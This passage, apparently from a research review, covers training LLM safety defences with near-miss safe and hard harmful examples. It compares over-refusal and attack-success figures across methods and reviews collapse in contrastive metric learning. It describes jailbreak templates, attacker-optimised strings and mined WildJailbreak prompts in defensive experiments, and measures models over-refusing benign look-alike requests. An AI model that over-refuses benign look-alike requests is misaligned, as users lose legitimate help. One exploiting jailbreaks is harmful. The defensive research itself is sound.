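Chen and colleagues retrained DCR on look-alikes from the same sources, and the result weakens the case that Lu, Xu and colleagues made for their loss. DCR beat ordinary fine-tuning on only 7 of 15 over-refusal scores and was lower on all six safety scores. One likely reason is that look-alikes made up 20% of the fine-tuning data, against roughly 1% in STL-aug. With enough look-alikes in the data, a contrastive stage may add little to fine-tuning. But this wasn't quite a fair test of DCR, because its designers developed it for base models that had not yet learned to refuse. Chen and colleagues applied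 it to chat models that already refused too much, and kept its other settings unchanged.

### Matched safe prompts in filters and detectors

Developers of safety filters face the same problem in a simpler setting, because a filter only has to label prompts and they don't need to preserve its other abilities. The training data for *HaloGuard 1.0* follows a written policy that lists 2,416 narrow types of harm. For each type, the developers wrote a benign counterpart with the same topic and much of the same vocabulary but a legitimate purpose, such as journalism, law or detection. For instance, the counterpart of a request for help with arson might be a question about how fire investigators recognise accelerants and pour patterns.

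Most of the prompts in the finished data are safe. Of about 1.26 million prompts, 35% are harmful, 48% are safe but close to a particular type of harm, and 17% are ordinary requests. The developers include ordinary requests because they distinguish false alarms on safe prompts that resemble harmful ones from false alarms on everyday prompts that merely have an odd format or an aggressive tone. They also apply the same disguises, such as role play or unusual encodings, to both harmful and safe prompts, so that a model can't use the disguise to predict the label.

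The smaller version of the filter has 0.8 billion parameters and wrongly flags 4.3% of safe prompts on average. Its mean F1 over seven benchmarks is 90.9, where F1 is a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that are correct. The best other model in the comparison has 7 billion parameters and scores 87.0. These figures don't isolate what the counterparts contribute, because they also reflect the rest of the pipeline, including the filter's size, its 46 languages and its adversarial data. The filter trains on the standard next-token loss with no contrastive term, so if the counterparts do help, near-miss safe examples are useful outside contrastive training too.

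Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, apply the idea to a small detector that reads a model's activations and triggers a refusal. They wrapped both harmful and benign training prompts in jailbreak templates, so that the detector had to respond to the underlying request rather than the template. On Falcon-Mamba-7B, they let an attacker optimise a string of characters against the defence. The detector fired on all 100 attacked prompts, and attack success fell from 15.0% to 1.0%.

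Bosco and Srinivasan also found that what a classifier learns from some kinds of near misses can transfer poorly to others. Their classifier, trained on the model's activations, separated harmful prompts from closely matched safe ones with an AUROC of 1.00. When they withheld the hardest category of XSTest from its training, it scored only 0.78 on that category. Picking out the hardest category exaggerates the drop, but the result resembles X-Boundary's, where look-alikes from one source helped most on tests from that source. Variety seems to matter as much as closeness to the boundary when choosing near-miss safe examples.

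### What this concedes to the other two views

The ablations support the first view in that they confirm a few well-chosen examples can change a model's behaviour more than a new loss does. But the examples that had this effect were safe ones, and they changed over-refusal. In X-Boundary, adding near-miss safe examples lowered ActorAttack's success rate on Llama 3 only from 16.5% to 15.0%. Adding multi-turn attack data to the harmful examples had already lowered it from 36.5% to 16.5%. That earlier drop supports the first view more directly, although the added data came from the same kind of attack as the test.

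The two kinds of near miss also work together. On Llama 3, the circuit-breaker model trained on single-turn data and the finished X-Boundary model have similar over-refusal, with X-Boundary lower on three tests and slightly higher on PHTest. Yet ActorAttack succeeds 36.5% of the time against the first and 16.5% against the second. A developer with a limit on over-refusal could not have used the multi-turn data without something to offset its side effects. A lack of safe examples may therefore limit the robustness achievable in practice, even if adding them does not make a model more robust by itself.

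Some results also support the view that the objective matters more. The separate loss helped on look-alikes from unfamiliar sources and undid the damage to Mistral's robustness, and GOAL beat fine-tuning on identical data in all three models. The objective may even have determined whether the defence worked on a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 into Llama 8B, where circuit breakers lowered ActorAttack's success only from 83.5% to 77.5%, while X-Boundary lowered it to 34.0%. Lu, Liu and colleagues did not test whether the loss or the safe examples caused the difference on that model. It is less clear that the objective has to be contrastive, since the larger gain in GOAL came from correcting gradients.

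A more decisive experiment would replace the harmful-looking safe prompts with ordinary benign ones while keeping the loss and the number of examples fixed. The ablations in X-Boundary and DCR add, remove or rebalance data, but none makes this swap. X-Boundary comes closest, because over-refusal was still high when its retain set contained ordinary conversations but no harmful-looking safe prompts.

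## Do harder harmful examples beat randomly chosen ones?

A direct test of whether the choice of negatives decides the outcome would keep the model, loss and amount of data fixed and change only the harmful prompts used in training. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 workshop paper, comes close. It compares the hardest half of a pool of jailbreak prompts with a random half of the same pool, both with and without near-miss safe examples.

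### The hardest half against a random half

The 5,000 prompts came from WildJailbreak, a large collection of jailbreaks, and the model to be trained generated the 64 answers to each. An answer counted as harmful if at least two of three safety classifiers labeled it harmful. A prompt's hardness is the share of its answers that were harmful, so a prompt with 16 harmful answers has a hardness of 0.25.

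The researchers kept only the prompts that drew both harmful and safe answers, which left 2,388 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 2,488 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. For each prompt, they picked one of the model's safe answers at random as the training target. They used the same target wherever that prompt appeared, so the versions of the training set differ only in which prompts they include.

The researchers dropped prompts that failed every time, because none of their 64 answers could serve as a safe target. This removed only five prompts for the 8B model and eight for the 3B model, so it can hardly have changed the results. These are the hardest prompts, however, and the researchers suggest a stronger model could write safe answers for them. Circuit breakers and the triplet loss would not need such answers, since they push the model's internal representation of a harmful exchange away from its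 original position without specifying a safe reply.

Prompts at the other end of the pool teach the model very little. On the 8B model, 39% of the easier half drew exactly one harmful answer in 64 tries, so the training target is the kind of answer the model already gives 63 times out of 64. A simplified calculation shows how weak the signal is. Let p be the model's current probability of answering safely, and suppose that training only has to raise p. The loss is −log p, and its slope with respect to the log-odds of p has size

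1 − p

which is the prompt's hardness. A prompt that fails once in 64 tries gives a push of 0.016, while one that fails half the time gives a push of 0.5, about 32 times as large. This resembles the zero-gradient argument for the triplet loss, except that the push fades gradually and never quite stops. (Real training also teaches the wording of the target, which the calculation leaves out.)

For this reason, the researchers compare the models after each has trained on half its pool. The mixed versions alternate the same harmful prompts with an equal number of benign prompts that look like jailbreaks, each paired with a helpful answer. The first results column below gives the attack success rate on WildJailbreak's test prompts. The others give refusal rates for benign look-alikes from WildJailbreak and from WildGuardMix, a related collection, and for plain benign prompts.

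| Model and training data | Attack success | Look-alikes refused, WildJailbreak | Look-alikes refused, WildGuardMix | Plain benign refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, original | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.2% | 4.5% |
| 8B, hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 80.4% | 32.0% |
| 8B, random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 74.3% | 35.7% |
| 8B, hardest half, mixed | 5.1% | 49.0% | 51.2% | 14.3% |
| 8B, random half, mixed | 7.9% | 30.0% | 39.8% | 16.7% |
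| 3B, original | 20.1% | 14.3% | 21.8% | 5.1% |
| 3B, hardest half | 1.1% | 90.0% | 94.1% | 55.1% |
| 3B, random half | 0.9% | 91.4% | 92.3% | 43.5% |
| 3B, hardest half, mixed | 3.4% | 66.2% | 72.5% | 19.0% |
| 3B, random half, mixed | 6.8% | 52.4% | 54.5% | 13.7% |

When training includes no benign look-alikes, choosing the hardest harmful examples hardly beats choosing at random. On the 8B model, training on the hardest half lowers attack success by 9.4 points, compared with 8.4 for a random half. On the 3B model, attack success is so close to zero with either half that selection can't improve it further. Both 3B versions reach this level largely by refusing anything that looks like a jailbreak, including most of the benign look-alikes.

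Choosing harder harmful examples has a visible effect once the training data also includes benign look-alikes. The 8B model then lets through about 35% fewer attacks when trained on the hardest half rather than a random half, and the 3B model about 50% fewer. Attack success on harmful prompts from WildGuardMix is also lower, at 2.9% against 4.4% for the 8B model and 1.8% against 3.8% for the 3B model. But models trained on the hardest half also refuse more benign look-alikes, by 11 to 19 percentage points depending on the model and test set.

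The random half was already fairly hard, because the researchers had removed the prompts that never drew a harmful answer. For the 8B model, the paper's distribution implies an average hardness of roughly 38% in the hardest half and 21% in the random half. A random draw from the original 5,000 prompts would average about 10%. About half of the prompts in the random half are also in the hardest half. The experiment probably understates what mining can add, because a team that did no mining would have started from an easier set.

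### Improvement or trade-off

A method that blocks more attacks but also refuses more harmless requests may only have made the model more cautious. The paper concludes that choosing the hardest prompts shifts the balance toward safety. The researchers suggest that training on the hardest prompts makes the model aggressively refuse anything that resembles a jailbreak, while training on a broader set helps it make finer distinctions.

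The published figures allow a rough check. A developer with both random-half models, one trained with look-alikes and one without, could split requests between them at random and, by changing the proportions, reach any point on the straight line between their results. On the 8B model, a combination with 5.1% attack success would refuse about 58% of the WildJailbreak look-alikes, while the mixed hardest-half model refuses 49%. On the 3B model, the equivalent figures are 75% and 66%. Hard selection therefore gives a refusal rate on look-alikes about nine points lower than this combination on both models.

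However, random prompts might do better with a different share of look-alikes. As attack success approaches zero, each further reduction comes with a much larger rise in refusal of look-alikes. Refusal rises by about 2 points for each point drop in attack success between the original 8B model and the mixed random-half model, and by about 10 between the mixed and unmixed random-half models. If this rate increases steadily, a random-half 8B model with 5.1% attack success would refuse between 36% and 58% of the look-alikes. For a 3B model with 3.4% attack success, the range is 62% to 75%. The results for the hardest half fall inside both ranges, so hard selection could be better than random selection, equal to it or worse.

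An experiment could settle this by training on each half with several proportions of look-alikes, such as one for every four harmful prompts, one for every two, and one for each. Plotting refusal against attack success would then give a curve for each half. If the curve for the hardest half lay below the other, training on that half would give fewer refusals at the same level of safety. If the curves coincided, a developer could get the same result by adjusting the proportion of look-alikes instead of mining hard examples.

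Varying the length of training would also help. By the simplified calculation above, the hardest half pushes the 8B model toward safe answers about 1.8 times as strongly as the random half, because its average hardness is that much higher. Some of the difference between the two might disappear if the model trained on the random half for more steps.

### How far the result reaches

This experiment used ordinary fine-tuning on the model's answers, with no contrastive loss. Under the triplet loss of Simko and colleagues, by contrast, no harmful exchange is easy at the start, so easy prompts may be less wasteful. They report that adding generated harmful examples gave the best model in their ablation, but they did not compare hard and random selections from a fixed pool.

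The comparison also mixes the effect of selecting harder prompts with the effect of their order. Training went through the hardest half from hardest to easiest, but through the random half in random order. The learning rate fell for most of the run, so the hardest prompts mostly came when updates were large. Shuffling the hardest half would separate the two effects.

Each result comes from a single training run, and both models belong to the Llama 3 family. The refusal rates on the WildJailbreak look-alikes are all consistent with a test of 210 prompts. At that size, gaps of 19 and 14 points are about four and three standard errors, so the choice of test prompts is unlikely to explain them. Variation between training runs could still account for part of the gaps, although both models show a gap in the same direction.

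### Hard examples before and after a shift

An image-classification experiment with three runs per condition gives a less encouraging result. In *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers*, Zimmerman, Bobe and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find man-made objects in sonar images of the seabed, where rocks can look much like targets. After a first stage of training, they selected the 5,000 background images that the model rated most target-like and trained it on those and all the known targets. The control used 5,000 randomly chosen background images instead.

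The metric was AUPRC, a score from 0 to 1 that suits searches for rare targets. The model trained on the mined set scored 0.0045 lower than the one trained on the random set, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.0119, so the difference was within the margin of error. Neither model was measurably better than the one from the first stage. Giving the model five times as many trainable weights did not change the result.

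Zimmerman and colleagues suggest that mining drew its hard examples from the wrong images. The model already separated targets from background almost perfectly on its training images, with an AUROC of 99.9%, and the test images came from different locations. The few training images that were still hard for it need not resemble those that would be hard at a new location. The one benefit of mining was that the model's confidence matched its accuracy more closely, with an average gap of 0.003 when trained with mined images and 0.015 with random ones.

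This stage used a classification loss, so the study is not quite a test of hard negatives in contrastive learning. The next stage used a contrastive loss, which changed AUPRC by only 0.0002. The earlier stages had already produced most of the separation that the contrastive loss rewards.

For safety training, the equivalent of a new location is a new kind of attack. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* mined prompts on which the model still failed fairly often, which avoided the problem of searching data the model had already mastered. But its main test prompts came from the same collection as its training prompts. WildGuardMix is only a weak test of a shift, because Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, found that their samples of the two collections shared some prompts. Repeating the comparison with multi-turn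 attacks, for instance, would show whether hard prompts keep their advantage.

### A contrastive detector that refined the wrong distinction

In their own experiment, Qiu and Li use a contrastive loss to train a separate detector, not the language model it protects. In the first phase, they train a small text encoder to place harmful inputs near each other and far from benign ones, using pairs formed from the safety labels. They then group the inputs of each class into clusters. The detector classifies a new input as harmful or benign according to the class of the nearest cluster centre, called a prototype. On three datasets of single prompts or question–answer pairs, this phase raised the detector's accuracy by 9 to 17 points.

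A second phase sorts harmful inputs into clusters and treats inputs from different clusters as negatives for each other. Harmful and benign inputs also remain negatives for each other. After each round, the harmful inputs are sorted again with the updated encoder. The added negatives are harder to tell apart because two harmful requests usually have more in common than a harmful one and a benign one. However, this phase does not look for benign inputs that resemble harmful ones.

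Five rounds of refinement lowered the detector's AUROC from 0.986 to 0.961 on WildGuardMix and from 0.877 to 0.833 on BeaverTails, a set of question–answer pairs. The harmful clusters moved apart as intended, but harmful and benign inputs became less separated. Qiu and Li attribute the decline to a mismatch between the second phase's training objective and the detector's task. RepBend and the triplet loss instead draw harmful texts together, and in those methods the clustering term improved safety.

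The results were better on a set of multi-turn conversations. When the detector was given the conversation so far, its accuracy rose from 63.4% before refinement to 89.3% after five rounds. The first figure is low because the unrefined detector flagged every conversation, harmful or not. The detector's decision threshold also rose from 0.25 to 0.60 over those rounds, so the gain may not be due entirely to refining the encoder. When the same attacks were written as single prompts, accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.7%.

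### Other comparisons with random selection

Several other recent studies compare selected data with random data, but most select for something other than hardness. *DOG-DPO* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) selects from preference pairs, each made up of a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt. It computes the difference between the two answers' representations, then chooses a set of pairs whose differences are large and point in many directions, which selects mainly for coverage.

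The selected set contained 30,000 pairs from a pool of 259,000. On Llama-3.2-3B, the average attack success rate over four tests was 25.4% for the original model, 18.9% with random pairs, 3.4% with selected pairs and 2.3% with the whole pool. On the larger Llama-3.1-8B, random pairs lowered the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak method, from 81.7% to 6.5%, and selected pairs lowered it to 0.2%. Random pairs thus achieved about 30% of the improvement from selected pairs in the first experiment and over 90% in the second. The two experiments differ in training method and tests as well as model size, so it is hard to say why random pairs were so much more effective in the second.

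Ranking pairs by the size of the difference alone raised attack success on WildJailbreak from 10.5% to 25.5%. Zhang and colleagues explain that pairs with large differences are easy for the model and produce small gradients. This supports the idea that easy examples waste training, but their better method improved results by avoiding redundant pairs and did not seek out the hardest ones.

*Pharmacist* (2025) tests whether safety training survives later fine-tuning on harmful data. It trains a selector to rank safety examples by quality and importance. Models trained on the selected examples had a harmfulness score 3.54% lower on average than models trained on a random subset, and 15.14% lower than models trained on examples selected by TaskVary, an existing method. This implies that TaskVary did considerably worse than random choice.

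Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compare hard contrastive examples with random ones in *Yuvion VL*, a model that moderates images and text. They find categories that the model confuses and show it several similar images together, so that it has to tell them apart. Replacing these groups with random ones lowered accuracy from 84.7% to 81.3% on landmark recognition and from 70.2% to 65.1% on visual reasoning, an average loss of 4.3 points. Removing image shuffling and single-image examples, which stop the model from relying on shortcuts such as image position, lowered accuracy by 15.4 points. In this experiment, how the model was trained on the groups mattered over three times as much as how the groups were selected. The training loss is ordinary next-token prediction, and neither test measures safety, so the result shows only that mining hard examples can help a model make fine distinctions.

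Results from selected examples are hard to interpret without a random control. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that training on 700 selected examples from WildJailbreak made models about as safe as training on all 40,000. It compares its selection with the full set, keyword filtering and selection by a judge model, but not with a random subset of 700. Random examples might have worked nearly as well. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, training on about 1,200 prompts chosen randomly from a filtered pool lowered attack success on the 8B model from 11.5% to 3.1%.

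The pool also affects how well random selection does. Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, found that many of OR-Bench's 80,000 safe prompts, which are supposed to look harmful, lie close to plainly benign ones, and models seldom refuse them. A random draw from such a pool would contain few real near misses, so selecting harder examples would help more than in a pool where most prompts are already difficult.

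In two studies outside contrastive training, difficult examples helped little or made results worse. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) tested safety filters that reason before they classify a prompt. The researchers had a filter classify each training example four times, and it was right all four times on 85% of them. A second round of fine-tuning with extra copies of the difficult examples brought only marginal gains, and reinforcement learning on those examples lowered the overall score. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) found that difficult examples significantly degraded preference training across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It measured general answer quality with a reward model, so it does not show how difficult examples affect safety.

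## Do very hard negatives make training collapse?

In metric learning, training on the hardest negatives sometimes makes a model collapse, which means it gives every input nearly the same representation. Researchers disagree about when this happens, and nearly all the evidence comes from work on images.

### Two conflicting results

To avoid collapse early in training, Schroff and colleagues used semi-hard negatives in *FaceNet*, which satisfy

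d(a, p) < d(a, n) < d(a, p) + m

This rule probably helps because collapse would reduce the loss on hard negatives but increase it on semi-hard ones. In a collapsed model all distances are zero, so every triplet has a loss of m. Before collapse, a hard negative produces a loss above m and a semi-hard negative produces a loss below it. For the triplets in the first worked example, collapse would lower the hard one's loss from 0.30 to 0.20 but raise the semi-hard one's from 0.10 to 0.20. A network that cannot yet tell faces apart, and that trains only on hard negatives, can therefore reduce its loss quickly by collapsing.

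Two years later, Hermans, Beyer and Leibe (2017), in *In Defense of the Triplet Loss for Person Re-Identification*, got their best results from the hardest negatives. Their task was to find the same pedestrian in images from different cameras. Each batch held several images of each of several people. For every image, they took the farthest image of the same person and the nearest image of anyone else:

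L = ReLU( max d(a, p) − min d(a, n) + m )

They compared this method, "batch hard", with other ways of choosing triplets, using a network trained from scratch on batches of 128 images. The scores below are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when all images of the right person rank near the top. The soft margin replaces the ReLU's cut-off with a smooth curve that approaches zero.

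| Triplets | m = 0.1 | m = 0.2 | m = 0.5 | m = 1.0 | Soft margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.8 | 41.7 | 43.5 | 43.6 | 48.4 |
| Hard, from a search of the training data | 16.6 (stuck) | 61.4 | 32.0 (stuck) | 41.5 | 46.6 |
| All in the batch | 59.4 | 60.5 | 60.3 | 62.1 | 61.0 |
| Hardest in the batch | 65.1 | 65.3 | 65.1 | 63.8 | 65.8 |

The hardest triplets in the batch beat the other three choices at every margin. But hard triplets from a wider search gave erratic results, and two of the five runs that used them got stuck. The search also lengthened training from 7 hours to 20.

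Hermans and colleagues suggest that their result differs from *FaceNet*'s because the hardest example in a small random batch is only moderately hard compared with the whole collection. If one negative in 1,000 lies closer to the anchor than the positive does, a batch of 128 with 124 negatives has about a 12% chance of containing such a negative, while a *FaceNet* batch of 1,800 with about 1,760 negatives has about an 83% chance. Searching a larger pool also finds more labelling errors, such as the images in this collection that show two people.

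Hermans and colleagues' training logs show that the network first pulls all the representations toward their common centre. The representations then have to pass one another to reach their own clusters, and training collapses if they get stuck. The researchers saw collapse only with networks that were too weak or with the wider search for hard triplets. They add that a large margin and a small initial spread make it more likely.

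The choice of distance may also matter. *FaceNet* used squared distances. In early trials, Hermans and colleagues found that training collapsed more readily with squared distances than with unsquared ones, although they did not run a side-by-side comparison. The slope of a squared distance shrinks to zero as two points meet, so the loss barely pushes apart points that have almost merged.

### How a close negative gets dragged along

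Batch size alone does not explain what goes wrong inside the network. Xuan, Stylianou and colleagues (2020), in *Hard negative examples are hard, but useful*, trace the failure to the gradients. They consider vectors of length 1 and a loss like InfoNCE with a single negative and a temperature of 1. If training could move the vectors directly, one step would give

a_new = a + k·p − k·n

p_new = p + k·a

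n_new = n − k·a

where k is the size of the step. The positive moves toward the anchor and the negative moves away, as intended. The trouble begins when the network rescales the vectors to length 1. If n points almost the same way as a, subtracting a little of a mainly shortens n, and rescaling restores the lost length.

Let S_ap and S_an be the cosine similarities of the positive and the negative to the anchor. For small steps, and if the positive and the negative lie in perpendicular directions from the anchor, the paper's formulas reduce to

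ΔS_ap ≈ 2k(1 − S_ap²)

ΔS_an ≈ −2k(1 − S_an²)

For a hard triplet with S_ap = 0.6, S_an = 0.95 and k = 0.05, the positive's similarity rises by 0.064, but the negative's falls by only 0.010.

In reality, training moves the vectors only by changing the network's weights, and a change that moves one input tends to move its neighbours in the same way. Xuan and colleagues call this entanglement. They model it by adding a share of each change to the other:

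ΔS_an (total) = ΔS_an + e·S_ap·S_an·ΔS_ap

The change in S_ap has the same form, and e ranges from 0 (no entanglement) to 1 (complete entanglement). With e = 1, the negative's similarity in the example changes by −0.010 + 0.57 × 0.064, or about +0.027. It rises because the anchor's movement toward the positive pulls the negative along by more than the loss pushes it away. The positive's similarity also rises, by 0.058. If this continues, both similarities approach 1 and all three points merge.

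The same formulas give a second justification for *FaceNet*'s rule. When both similarities are above zero and the negative is less similar to the anchor than the positive is, the push on the negative is always larger than the drag. A semi-hard negative therefore moves away from the anchor even with complete entanglement.

Xuan and colleagues assumed this form of entanglement and did not derive it from a real network, but their training runs behaved as it predicts. With ordinary hard mining, the hard triplets moved toward a similarity of 1 on both measures within a dozen updates. Their remedy is to drop the pull toward the positive whenever the negative is closer:

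L = λ·S_an if S_an > S_ap, and the usual loss otherwise

They set λ to 1. In the example, with the same step size, the negative's similarity now falls by 0.010 instead of rising by 0.027. The table compares semi-hard mining with this loss used on the hardest negatives. The score is the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbour belongs to the right class.

| Collection | Semi-hard negatives | Hardest negatives, modified loss |
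|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 56.7 | 57.7 |
| Cars (CAR) | 67.9 | 73.4 |
| Online products | 81.0 | 81.9 |
| Shop clothing | 90.6 | 90.9 |
| Hotel rooms (Hotels-50K) | 18.8 | 29.2 |

The gain was largest on hotel rooms, where many triplets were still hard late in training. This supports the idea that semi-hard mining gains stability by leaving out useful examples.

All these networks were pretrained on a large general image collection, but training with ordinary hard mining still collapsed on birds, cars and hotel rooms. Pretraining therefore does not always prevent collapse. It may even have contributed here, because the pretrained network gave all bird pictures vectors pointing in roughly the same direction, and did the same for cars.

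Changing the positive can also avoid the problem. In *Improved Embeddings with Easy Positive Triplet Mining*, Xuan, Stylianou and Pless (2019) paired each anchor with the most similar image of its class in the batch. This leaves fewer negatives closer to the anchor than the positive is. On the car images, results improved with more images per class in the batch, up to about 16.

### Too many samples for the dimensions

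Xu, Hsieh and colleagues propose a different explanation in *Mathematical Justification of Hard Negative Mining via Isometric Approximation Theorem* (2022). They call an arrangement ideal if every example is at least as close to all members of its own class as to any member of another. They prove that, with a margin of zero, training on the hardest triplets is equivalent, up to constant factors, to moving the network toward the nearest ideal arrangement.

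A completely collapsed model meets this definition, because all its distances are zero and so none is larger than another. Xu and colleagues suggest that training collapses when the nearest ideal arrangement is collapsed, which is likely when samples far outnumber dimensions. Dimensions might matter because a space with n dimensions has room for n + 1 points equally far apart, so a small batch can separate its classes without much rearrangement. In a two-dimensional example with 20 random points, the nearest ideal arrangement that Xu and colleagues found squeezed the points into a small area.

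As evidence, they cite *FaceNet*, which used batches of thousands of samples in 128 dimensions, and Hermans and colleagues, who used batches of 72 samples in 128 dimensions. Hermans and colleagues used the batches of 72 for a larger pretrained network, which they trained after choosing their method. Their comparison of mining methods used batches of 128 samples. Xuan and colleagues' experiments provide further cases, if their hard-mining runs used the same number of dimensions as their final results.

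| Experiment | Samples per batch | Dimensions | Samples per dimension | Hardest negatives in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | about 1,800 | 128 | 14 | could collapse |
| Birds and cars | 128 | 64 | 2 | collapsed |
| Hotel rooms | 512 | 256 | 2 | collapsed |
| Online products and clothing | 512 | 512 | 1 | no collapse reported |
| Pedestrians, from scratch | 128 | 128 | 1 | worked |
| Pedestrians, pretrained | 72 | 128 | 0.6 | worked |

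The pattern fits well, since training failed only where the samples in a batch outnumbered the embedding dimensions. However, the bird, car and hotel room collections also had many hard triplets at the start, and Xuan and colleagues attribute the failures to that. Training on one collection with a fixed batch size and varying the number of dimensions would separate the two explanations.

There are also reasons to doubt that the ratio of samples to dimensions fully explains collapse. When Hermans and colleagues searched the training data for hard triplets, the run with a margin of 0.2 succeeded while those with 0.1 and 0.5 got stuck, although the data and dimensions were the same. Xu and colleagues assume a margin of zero, which gives a collapsed model zero loss, but with any positive margin its loss equals the margin.

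Their proof also requires the representations to have some minimum width in every direction. A batch of 72 points in 128 dimensions cannot meet this condition, because it always has zero width in some direction. The theorem therefore does not cover the small batches that supposedly escape collapse, so the prediction for them is only a hypothesis.

### Collapse within a class and repulsion from every anchor

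Collapse is sometimes the goal of training. In *Hard-Negative Sampling for Contrastive Learning*, Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) prove that when labels are available, a broad family of contrastive losses has the same best arrangement of embeddings, with or without hard negatives. This arrangement places each class at a single point, and it is the same one that Robinson and colleagues derived for extreme hardness. It is usually called neural collapse, although the classes remain distinct.

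Their experiments concern a different failure, dimensional collapse, in which the class averages spread over only a few of the available dimensions. Networks that started from random weights collapsed this way if either hard negatives or rescaling of the vectors was missing. With rescaling and suitably hard negatives, they could reach the best arrangement. Jiang and colleagues found similar behaviour across several datasets and batch sizes. Suitably hard negatives can thus prevent one kind of collapse, even though hard negatives risk causing another.

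In a recent drug discovery case, the negatives collapsed while the rest of the representation stayed intact. In *BindCLIP*, Qiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used InfoNCE to train a system to match pockets on protein surfaces with molecules that bind to them. They added hard negatives, molecules that closely resemble a known binder. To limit false negatives, they discarded candidates that docking software scored as better binders than the known binder.

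Each added molecule served as a negative for every pocket in the batch and as a positive for none, so training constantly pushed it away from the pockets. A two-dimensional plot shows the added molecules gathering in one distant region. They are no longer hard negatives there, because the model can reject them all together without learning what distinguishes each one from the real binder it resembles.

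Qiao and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the hard negatives near the molecules they resemble:

L = max(0, s̄ − s_hard + δ)

Here s_hard is the similarity between a real binder and its closest hard negative, s̄ is the binder's average similarity to the other binders in the batch, and δ is a margin. If s̄ is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, a hard negative with a similarity of 0.1 gets a penalty of 0.3, and one with a similarity of 0.45 gets none. Hard negatives may therefore separate from the real binder, but they have to stay closer to it than the other binders in the batch are on average.

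On LIT-PCBA, a screening benchmark, hard negatives gave an AUROC of 59.2%, compared with 58.9% for random ones, a difference well within the variation between runs. On BEDROC, which emphasises the top of the ranking, hard negatives scored 7.9 and random ones 7.2. The comparison did not include hard negatives without the penalty, so it does not measure how much damage the gathering would have done.

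### Would safety training collapse?

Simko and colleagues train on batches of 16 texts, and Llama 3 8B represents each token with 4,096 numbers at each layer. Each batch therefore has one text for every 256 dimensions, whereas *FaceNet* has 14 faces for every dimension. If the hypothesis of Xu and colleagues is right, safety training should be far from collapse. This prediction is extrapolated from small image networks, and nobody seems to have tested it on a language model. It also depends on what counts as a sample. If every token counts, 16 texts of 300 tokens each supply 4,800 vectors, slightly more than the 4,096 dimensions.

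The loss itself offers better protection. In *FaceNet*, the anchor, the positive and the negative all come from the network in training, so the network can shrink every distance at once. In the triplet safety loss, the positive for a benign text is its position in the frozen model, which training cannot move. Suppose that everything collapsed to a point 800 away from a benign text's old position. With the benign margin of 500, the loss for that text would be

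L_b = 800 − 0 + 500 = 1,300

If the text stayed where it was, at least 500 from the harmful average, its loss would be zero. Collapse therefore produces a large loss for benign texts, while in *FaceNet* the loss from collapse was only the margin of 0.2. The penalty for changed outputs increases the loss further, because a model that represented all benign prompts identically would predict the same next word for each.

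The results fit this reasoning, since all four models in the ablation kept their general abilities, which a collapse would have destroyed.

Entanglement is harder to rule out. Safety methods change weights that all texts share, and Simko and colleagues train only low-rank adapters, which restrict the change in each weight matrix to 16 directions. This restriction probably makes the representations of similar texts move even more alike. The distances they use avoid the rescaling problem, because the large margins make plain Euclidean distance dominate, and it still pushes points apart at full strength when they are close.

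The rescaling problem is most extreme in circuit breakers, which use cosine similarity. Each harmful text's representation starts out identical to its negative, so the loss is at its maximum but its gradient is zero. Training still gets started in practice, presumably because rounding errors create tiny differences that the optimiser then enlarges.

DCR seems more exposed to collapse, because its Circle loss concentrates on the hardest pairs and uses no frozen copy. But the loss weights pairs in a way that works much like the remedy of Xuan and colleagues. In the hard triplet, the positive has a similarity of 0.6 and a weight of 0.15, while the negative has a similarity of 0.95 and a weight of 0.70. The push is nearly five times as strong as the pull, which is enough in the entanglement formula to keep the negative moving away. The pull stops at a similarity of 0.75, so the loss does not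 drive either class to a single point.

### Benign near misses in the harmful cluster

RepBend and the triplet loss deliberately pull harmful representations together, so a shrinking distance between harmful texts is a sign of success. The danger is that benign near misses may be pulled in too, since entanglement implies that moving a harmful text's representation can also move a benign text with a similar representation.

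Suppose a harmful text moves 1,500, its margin in the triplet loss. If a benign question about the same subject shares 70% of that movement, it moves 1,050. The frozen copy prevents this only for the benign texts in the training set, which are mostly about ordinary topics. Simko and colleagues warn that their models may respond incoherently to benign inputs that they mistake for harmful ones. Holding near-miss safe examples in place during training directly addresses this problem, and it would explain part of the drop in over-refusal that such examples produced in X-Boundary.

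This partial collapse would be easy to miss, because the training loss and tests of mathematics or general knowledge could all look normal. Hermans and colleagues advise watching the lengths of the vectors, the distances between them and the share of triplets with nonzero loss, because with hard mining the loss curve can stay flat while the network improves. For safety training, the most useful addition would be the distance from held-out near-miss safe prompts to the average of the harmful prompts. If that distance shrinks during training while ordinary benign prompts stay in place, the model is grouping the near-miss prompts with the harmful ones.

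### Runaway distances are a different failure

When training collapses, distances shrink and the loss stalls near the margin. RepBend risks nearly the opposite problem, in which distances grow without limit and the loss keeps falling, which can look like progress.

The remedies differ as well. A margin stops distances from growing without limit but does not prevent collapse, and a large margin can make collapse more likely. Growing distances are not always harmful. The soft-margin loss of Hermans and colleagues kept pushing representations apart throughout training and achieved the best score in their comparison, probably because its push, unlike RepBend's, weakens as the distance grows.

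## Can the labels of near-miss examples be trusted?

Mining selects examples that the model represents like members of the other class. A benign prompt mislabeled as harmful meets this criterion because the model still represents it like other benign prompts. Mining therefore selects mislabeled examples at a much higher rate than random selection does.

### How mining concentrates errors

Take an invented collection of 10,000 examples, 300 of which (3%) have the wrong label. A developer keeps the hardest 500, and half of the errors turn out to be among them. Then 150 of the 500 examples are wrong, which is 30%. A random 500 would contain about 15. In general, the share of wrong labels in the mined set is

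e · r / k

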